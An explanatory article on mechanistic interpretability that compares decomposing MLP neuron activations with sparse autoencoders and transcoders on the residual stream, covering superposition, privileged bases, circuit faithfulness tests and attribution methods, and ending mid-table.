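# Decomposing MLP activations to find interpretable features in language models

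## Neurons, MLP layers and feature directions

Decomposing MLP activations is an approach in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. A language model contains many multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, each with thousands of simple units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons describes the model's computations poorly. Researchers using this approach look for small weighted groups of neurons that are active on the same inputs, and treat each group as a candidate for one interpretable feature, such as a day of the week or the topic of programming. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find these groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates one large table of numbers by the product of two smaller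 ones. The more common method is to train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, usually on a different part of the model, the residual stream.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes every position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it:

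$$r_{\ell} = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}_{\ell} + \mathrm{mlp}_{\ell}$$

Researchers call the running sum $r$ the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the sum with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best get the highest probability.

Let $h$ be the vector that enters an MLP layer. In its plain form the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_V\,\sigma(W_K h) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h)$$

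The matrix $W_K$ has one row $k_i$ for each neuron. The dot product $k_i \cdot h$ is large when $h$ points the same way as $k_i$. Applying the function $\sigma$ to each dot product separately gives the neuron's activation $a_i$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The matrix $W_V$ has one column $v_i$ for each neuron, and the layer adds up these columns, each multiplied by its activation. So the input direction $k_i$ determines when a neuron fires, and the neuron then adds (or "writes") a multiple of its output direction $v_i$ to the residual stream.

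Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described this equation as a memory in which $k_i$ is a key and $v_i$ the value stored under it. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest activation and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 6 activated on military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 on descriptions of television shows. Finding several patterns per neuron was an early hint that a neuron may not represent a single concept, although the patterns on one neuron can be related. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the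 layer's highest-ranked token differed from that of every individual neuron.

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied the values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Multiplying $v_i$ by the model's vocabulary matrix gives every token a score, which shows which words the neuron makes more likely. For one vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators could match 37% of the top tokens from sampled GPT-2 vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Leaving aside function words and punctuation, the share was 11.8% for a layer's whole output, compared with 36.7% for individual vectors. The whole output is much harder to interpret than the vectors that make it up, which is one reason to look at neurons before the layer adds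 them together.

### Gated neurons

Most current models use a slightly different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several designs in which each neuron has two input vectors. One gives a gate value $g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot h$, the other a linear value $u_i = w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot h$, and the activation is their product after the gate has passed through the nonlinearity:

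$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

In the SwiGLU variant, $\sigma$ is the Swish function, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. With parameters and computation held equal, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the ReLU model. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU.

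Gating matters for interpretation because it lets a neuron's activation be negative. A ReLU neuron's activation is zero or more, so the neuron either adds its output direction or does nothing. In a gated neuron, $u_i$ can have either sign. If the gate value is 4, Swish gives about 3.9. The activation is then about 7.9 if $u_i = 2$ and about −7.9 if $u_i = -2$, and in the second case the layer subtracts the output direction instead of adding it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate vector stands for "a verb comes next" and whose other two vectors both stand for the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens the residual stream's existing evidence for or against "review".

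Swish is a second, weaker source of negative values. It dips to about −0.28 when its input is slightly negative, which gives the activation the opposite sign to $u_i$.

The sign of an activation is also partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both $w^{\text{in}}_i$ and $v_i$ flips the sign of all the neuron's activations but leaves its effect unchanged. A negative activation therefore does not mean that something is absent or that the neuron is suppressing it. A method that decomposes these activations has to handle negative values, and Shafran and colleagues give this as their reason for using a factorisation that allows negative neuron weights.

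*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) studies the layer without the nonlinearity, so that $a_i = g_i u_i$. Each activation is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. This makes the layer far easier to analyse, but today's large models do not use it.

### Three places to read

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines three vectors that a researcher can record for each token around one MLP layer. The MLP activations are the vector of all the values $a_i$, after any gating and before multiplication by $W_V$. The MLP output is the result of that multiplication. The residual stream is the sum of that output, the token's starting vector and everything the other blocks have added so far.

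Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each MLP layer in the 8B model has 14,336 neurons, while the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The whole model therefore has 458,752 neurons, and each MLP layer's activation vector is 3.5 times as long as its output. The ratio varies between models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives 12,288 neurons per layer and 4,096 residual dimensions for Qwen 3 8B, a ratio of 3.

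The activations also have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out their coordinates, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. The MLP output and the residual stream do not have a privileged basis.

### Polysemantic neurons, features and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to one clean property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter test, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both.

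The usual response is to look at directions in activation space. A direction is a set of weights over all the coordinates, and a single neuron is the special case with only one nonzero weight. Suppose that two features with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$. The activation vector is then $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$, and each additional feature adds another term of the same form. Only this combination of features is linear. For example, whether a text is sarcastic can be a very complicated function of its words and still be represented by a single direction.

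Researchers have not settled on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admit this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues allow a feature to be any geometric structure, because some concepts seem to need several dimensions or a curved surface. Most work on decomposing activations uses a narrower definition, in which a feature is a direction that researchers propose as one unit of meaning or computation.

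The best-known explanation for why features might not line up with neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

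Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, but sharing works as long as they seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions of length one in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, which no method can distinguish from no feature being active.

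If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not imply that a layer has more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate them by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, yet the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone cannot establish. Searching for groups of neurons requires only that features be spread over several neurons, for whatever reason.

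### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of activation vectors. Given a vector $x$ from one place in the model, it computes a list of strengths $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

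The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero so that a few dictionary entries account for each vector. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature direction, and there are usually far more of these than dimensions. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have 32,768 features for vectors of 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of eight to one.

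A transcoder has the same shape but a different target. Its input $x$ is the vector that enters an MLP layer, and training pushes its output $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ towards what the layer would have produced:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

An SAE describes the contents of a vector, whereas a transcoder substitutes for the layer's computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) rated 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable, a difference too small to favor either method with samples of this size.

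Neither method requires a feature to be a combination of only a few of the model's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues note that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of a great many neurons.

### From a group of neurons to a direction

A group of neurons is a vector $z$ with one weight per neuron, most of them zero. If the neurons fire in those proportions, the layer adds the direction

$$f = W_V z = \sum_i z_i v_i$$

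to the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues use this equation to turn their groups into residual-stream features. It works in one direction only, as a toy layer with three ReLU neurons and a two-dimensional residual stream makes plain.

| Neuron | Input direction $k_i$ | Output direction $v_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

For the input $h = (1, 1)$, the three dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the activations are (1, 1, 0) and the output is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The input $h = (-½, -½)$ points the opposite way. Its dot products are −½, −½ and 1, so the activations are (0, 0, 1) and the output is again (1, 1). The two inputs activate entirely different neurons, but they can't be distinguished from the MLP output alone.

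These two groups are among many candidates, since any weights of the form $(1-t,\ 1-t,\ t)$ give the direction (1, 1). At $t = ½$, the weights are spread evenly over all three neurons. At $t = -1$, they are (2, 2, −1), which gated neurons can produce but ReLU neurons cannot. The pattern (1, 1, −1) adds nothing to the residual stream because its contributions cancel. The standard way to choose among the candidates is to take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), but this matches neither of the patterns that actually occurred. Requiring few active neurons does not identify a single candidate either, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both sparse.

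The ambiguity is much larger in Llama-3.1-8B, where $W_V$ maps 14,336 activations to 4,096 numbers. At least 10,240 independent activation patterns therefore produce zero output, and adding any of them to a group doesn't change the group's direction. To find out which neurons produced a given direction, a researcher has to record the activations.

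## Where to look: MLP activations, MLP outputs or the residual stream

Researchers first have to decide which vector to decompose. The MLP activations, the MLP output and the residual stream differ in length, in what they contain and in whether there is reason to expect a single coordinate to be interpretable. Researchers who train SAEs have mostly chosen the residual stream. Recent work on circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, has strengthened the case for the MLP activations.

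### Privileged bases

To test whether a vector has a privileged basis, we can rotate it, undo the rotation in whatever reads it next, and check whether the model's predictions change. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings, and it also works for the residual stream. Suppose that every block multiplies its update by a rotation matrix $R$ before writing it to the stream, and that every block multiplies the stream by $R^{-1}$ when reading it. The two matrices cancel, so each block receives the same input as before and the model makes the same predictions, even though the stream's coordinates now hold different numbers. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any particular coordinate to be meaningful on its own. The same is true of the MLP output, because the layer adds it directly to the stream.

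Rotating the inputs to an MLP's neurons and undoing the rotation after the ReLU can change what the model computes. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that the neurons are interpretable. Elhage and colleagues describe it as the minimum condition for it to make sense to ask whether they are, and in their toy models the features often didn't line up with the neurons.

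Real residual streams differ somewhat from the theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why some coordinates behave unusually in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why with a thought experiment. If a researcher rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates them back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

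This effect hasn't made the residual stream's coordinates useful for interpretation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found them no more interpretable than random directions.

### Arguments for the MLP activations

A feature in MLP activations specifies which neurons produce it, and a researcher can look up each neuron's input and output directions in the model's weights. A direction in the residual stream does not identify its source, because any earlier attention or MLP block may have written it. Even in one MLP layer's output, many different groups of neurons could produce the same direction.

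*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a more basic reason for choosing MLP activations. In a one-layer model with attention but no MLP, researchers can multiply the weight matrices together and describe the model without referring to some of its hidden vectors. The nonlinearity between an MLP's two weight matrices prevents this, so anyone explaining a model with an MLP layer has to deal with the activations at some point.

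Neurons are also already part of the model, so they don't have to be learned separately. Arora and colleagues point out that an SAE only approximates the vector it decomposes, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and that using SAEs to follow a model through its training takes extra computation. Neurons avoid both problems. These are advantages over learned dictionaries in general, but they favour MLP activations as the place to look because MLP outputs and the residual stream have no comparable ready-made units.

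### Arguments for the residual stream

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known residual-stream SAEs. They used activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, to train three SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

Their first reason was to save compute. The residual stream is shorter than the MLP activation vector, so an SAE for it needs fewer weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE with eight features per residual-stream dimension has about 270 million weights. An SAE with eight features per neuron in one MLP layer would have about 3.3 billion, because both the vector and the dictionary are 3.5 times as long. Bricken and colleagues had already calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and worried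 that training it might take more compute than training the original model.

The other reason was what Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Training does little to confine a feature to one layer, so several layers may each compute part of it. If the MLP in layer 10 writes a feature's direction with strength 0.4 and the MLP in layer 11 writes the same direction with strength 0.6, each MLP's output contains only part of the feature, whereas the residual stream after layer 11 contains all of it. The stream also contains everything the attention blocks have written up to that point.

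Templeton and colleagues said this only partly avoids the problem. If layer 30 also contributes to the feature, an SAE halfway through the model misses that contribution. They would have preferred to use transcoders or something similar on the MLP layers, but found it especially hard to reconcile these with features that several layers share. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

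The MLP output is a compromise between the MLP activations and the residual stream. It isolates one layer's update in a vector with as many dimensions as the residual stream, which suits an SAE. But it has no privileged basis, omits other layers' contributions, and doesn't show which neurons produced the update.

### From MLP activations to the residual stream

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. One neuron in the model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The SAE features were more specific. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features: one fired mainly on letters,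 another mainly on digits, and a third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers had not expected the model to distinguish those strings from other base64.

To check whether the features were peculiar to one model, they also trained a second model with the same design but different random seeds, and looked for each feature's closest counterpart in it. The median correlation between counterparts was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. Using a one-layer model made some other checks easier. No further layers follow its MLP, so a researcher can read a feature's effect on the next token almost directly from the weights, which isn't possible for most layers of a large model.

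Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated Bricken and colleagues' decomposition of MLP activations on another one-layer model and described the results in a comment included with their paper. About 92% of the features were dense combinations of neurons. A single neuron accounted well for about 4% of the features, and between two and ten neurons for another 4%. Nanda also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest, and concluded that the neuron basis was still privileged.

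Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They reported "mixed success" with MLP layers. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead, meaning that they never activated on any text. Except in the early layers, training twice as many features as neurons might leave fewer than half active enough to interpret, and so fewer usable features than neurons. More features survived when the researchers used separate matrices for encoding and decoding instead of one for both. They concluded that their training methods were best suited to the residual stream.

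That conclusion is about training and is little evidence of where a model's features are. Bricken and colleagues trained on far more data (8 billion vectors, compared with 5 to 50 million), used separate matrices and reset dead features during training. Dead features also occur outside MLP layers. The three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs were all trained on the residual stream, and about 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest.

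Residual-stream SAEs lose information too. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream after one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, using fewer than 300 features per token on average.

Later collections of ready-made SAEs cover several sites. Llama Scope includes SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could compare the sites on the same model and task.

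### A test on subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues made that comparison with a benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2025). The model reads the beginning of a sentence and has to continue it with a verb that agrees with the subject. The benchmark has four tasks, each with its own sentence template.

| Task | Sentence beginning | Correct verb | Incorrect verb |
|---|---|---|---|
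| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural, so that the other verb becomes correct. For each task, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

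A circuit here is a set of units, such as neurons, with the same neuron at two token positions counting as two units. To test a circuit, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average value and measured how much the model still preferred the correct verb. The measure of preference, $m$, is the score (logit) that the model gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the incorrect one. They then computed

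$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average preference of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average preference when every unit is set to its average value. Only the circuit works normally for $m(C)$, and only the rest of the model works normally for $m(\overline{C})$. Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated model scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the rest of the model scores 1.2, the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

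A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Both measures are necessary because a model may have two ways of doing the same task. A circuit that contains only one of them could be perfectly faithful even though the rest of the model could still do the task.

The researchers compared seven kinds of unit. Four were the coordinates of the MLP activations, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. The other three were SAE features for the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. For each kind, they ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top $k$ and varied $k$ to see how quickly the scores approached 1 and 0.

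### Integrated gradients and RelP

Measuring each unit's importance directly means changing it and rerunning the model, which would take too many runs with 458,752 neurons at every token position. Attribution methods instead use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A gradient is the slope of $m$ with respect to a unit's value, and multiplying it by the size of a change in that value estimates the effect on $m$.

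The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope varies. For example, if $m$ stays at 0 until a neuron's activation reaches 1 and then rises by 1 for each additional unit, raising the activation from 0 to 3 raises $m$ by 2. But the slope is 0 at the start, which gives an estimate of 0, and 1 at the end, which gives an estimate of 3.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over the whole path. Let $x$ be the original sentence, $x'$ its partner, and $\Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$ the difference in the unit's value between them. The score is

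$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v \,=\, v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for two thirds of the path, so with enough steps the score approaches 3 × ⅔ = 2, the correct answer. Each step requires one backward pass through the model. Arora and colleagues used ten steps and cite earlier findings that the method is noisy in deep models.

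RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model, in which some quantities stay fixed at the values they had for the sentence in question:

- the number by which each normalisation step divides the vector;
- the attention weights, which set how much each position takes from the others;
- the factor $1/(1+e^{-g})$ in the Swish function, where $g$ is the gate value.

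The copy gives exactly the same output as the original for that sentence, but its slopes no longer reflect the bends in these functions. The score is again a difference times a slope:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{copy}}}{\partial v}$$

In gated neurons, RelP uses a "half rule", which halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies a gate value by a linear value. With the Swish factor fixed at $s$, a neuron's activation is $a = s\,g\,u$, where $g$ is the gate value before Swish and $u$ is the linear value. Multiplying each input by its slope gives $g \cdot su$ for the gate and $u \cdot sg$ for the linear value, which add up to $2a$. For a neuron with $g = 4$ and $u = 2$, the activation is about 7.9, but the two shares add up to about 15.7. Without the half rule, the scores would double each time a path passed through an MLP layer.

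Arora and colleagues developed RelP at the same time as Jafari and colleagues, and adopted their name for it. Arora's group also tried it on a benchmark made up of larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. RelP scored 0.08, level with the best existing method, while random selection scored 0.74. RelP is therefore a sound method by this measure, but it has an advantage with single neurons and no clear one with large components.

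### How large the circuits were

With integrated gradients, circuits in MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits in MLP outputs at similar faithfulness and completeness, though SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Those are less than 0.05% of the model's neurons, and the share is even smaller if each neuron is counted separately at each token position. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and the SAEs on the residual stream not at all.

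Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the factor of 100. This is plausible because a neuron with activation $a_i$ contributes $a_i v_i$ to the output, and $v_i$ generally has nonzero values in all 4,096 coordinates. Preserving the effect of one important neuron can therefore require a great many output coordinates. The importance scores also fit this explanation. In the MLP activations, a few units had much larger scores than the rest, and the important units came from many different layers. The most important MLP-output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers.

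However, the factor of 100 compares coordinates. It does not show that the MLP output lacks anything the task needs, since SAEs on MLP outputs gave small circuits from those same vectors. The result means that the neurons already provide a compact set of units, while getting one at the other sites requires a trained dictionary.

The main findings held up when the researchers varied the experiment. In one version, they found the circuits by measuring each activation against zero instead of using the partner sentences. In another, they set the excluded units to zero instead of their averages. MLP activations gave the smallest circuits in both. Google's Gemma-2-2B again showed a roughly 100-fold difference between activations and outputs, and Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern. In both models, the neurons remained competitive with SAEs, and using a wider SAE made little difference on the 2B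 model.

It is hard to tell from this comparison whether neurons or SAEs are better. Circuit size depends on the attribution method as well as the units, as the change from integrated gradients to RelP showed, so a better method might shrink the SAE circuits too. An SAE circuit could also include the SAE's error term, the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which counts as a unit even though it has no interpretation. The comparison also left out SAEs on MLP activations, the site that Bricken and colleagues used, so we can't separate the effect of the site from the effect of learning a dictionary.

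The connections between neurons were much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between them and removed the weakest. They needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

Besides agreement, which is a simple grammatical task, Arora and colleagues traced a chain of reasoning. They used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Lindsey and colleagues had studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To answer "Austin", a model may first have to work out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had found such intermediate steps in a different model by using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

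The new experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions of this kind, without partner sentences. The researchers attributed the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens to individual neurons and kept each neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it. They excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every dataset and at many token positions. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then picked out 23 neurons whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues used.

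To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. For five of the six groups, this changed the top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not the capital of Texas. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. Changing the activation of just one neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on more than half of the questions in the dataset.

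These interventions are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step and that some neurons take part in it, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is interpretable. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions and already knew which categories to look for. The other 234 neurons remain unexplained. Some of the chosen neurons also fit their labels only loosely. The description of one "Dallas" neuron mainly mentions Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron mentions words ending in "un".

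### Small circuits and polysemantic neurons

A small circuit for one task does not show that each neuron in it has one meaning. The agreement sentences come from four templates, so most other inputs that might activate the neurons never appear. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, chemistry and Spanish verbs would look the same in this test as one that responds only to plural subjects. Removing the partner sentences makes the method more widely usable, but the sentences still come from the same templates.

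Arora and colleagues examined a 500-unit circuit for the prepositional-phrase task, and their descriptions of its neurons fit the task to varying degrees. One neuron in layer 17 is positive on plural nouns in several languages, as the task would suggest. Another, in layer 19, is negative on plural English subjects and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The automatic labels for other neurons in the circuit include production processes in chemistry and the word "Times". These neurons may have several meanings, or the labels may be poor.

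An experiment on addition shows how hard it is to tell the difference. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that mattered only when the answer ended in a particular digit. They found a good match for every digit. When they looked for neurons that matched remainders after division by other numbers, they found hardly any except for 2 and 5, which both divide 10. The digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be an accident of searching so many candidates.

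One of these neurons almost perfectly picked out sums ending in 1, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists, and no simple meaning connects the two. Another picked out sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. That neuron may have a single meaning, numbers that end in 7, which the description only partly captures.

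Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may be making MLP layers sparser, which could help interpretation. However, an example from Bricken and colleagues shows that training can still favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

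Even a circuit of 200 neurons is too large for a person to understand neuron by neuron. Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for principled ways of clustering the neurons.

### What MLP activations leave out

MLP layers do not move information between token positions. In "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to carry the subject's grammatical number past another noun to the position before the verb. The circuit for this task has mid-layer neurons for noun number at "secretaries" and "near", and late-layer neurons for verb number at "cars". Attention carries the information between these positions, and a list of neurons cannot describe how it does this.

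When the researchers tested a circuit of 200 neurons, they set the other neurons to their average values but let the attention blocks keep running. The 200 neurons can therefore do the task with the help of all the model's attention heads, not by themselves. RelP also holds the attention weights fixed, so it gives a neuron no credit for changing which earlier words a later attention block draws on.

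The residual stream contains the results of attention and information that no MLP layer has changed. An SAE on the stream can find a feature that attention alone has written, but a decomposition of MLP activations can find it only if some neurons respond to it. Templeton and colleagues expect attention to have a problem similar to that of MLP layers, with many features spread over several heads. Reading the stream shows the combined result but does not identify the heads involved.

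Some features are also hard to recover because several MLP layers produce them together. Decomposing one layer's activations can identify the neurons in that layer that contribute to such a feature, but it misses the contributions of other layers. To recover the whole feature, a researcher has to combine neurons from different layers or read the residual stream after the last contributing layer.

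## Whether single neurons are enough

The circuits for subject–verb agreement contained few neurons, but the experiment couldn't show whether each of those neurons has one meaning. If single neurons are already interpretable, any method that combines them has to find groups of neurons that explain something the individual neurons do not. Researchers who train SAEs have generally assumed that neurons are too polysemantic to study one at a time. Since 2025, several research teams have checked this assumption by running the same tests on neurons as on SAE and transcoder features.

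### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. In sparse probing, the classifier may use only $k$ neurons. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, picks the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between the two sets, and fits a linear classifier to them. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

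In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models and found that a few neurons were often enough to detect a concept. Early layers tended to use combinations of neurons for features such as common word pairs, while middle layers seemed to have single neurons for broader properties of the context. These results supported the view that small sets of neurons represent many concepts.

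A high score doesn't show that a neuron represents the concept, though. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on every French text, 0 on every English text and 10 on legal citations. If the dataset contains only French and English texts without legal citations, the neuron detects French with an AUC of 1, even though it responds far more strongly to legal citations.

### Neurons on an SAE benchmark

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with ready-made SAEs for MLP outputs, using SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. They tested GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons needed no training. In one version, the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons for each token. They also tested an MLP layer with random weights to see what score a method can get without any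 learned structure.

These are the results for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | SAE | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Random layer |
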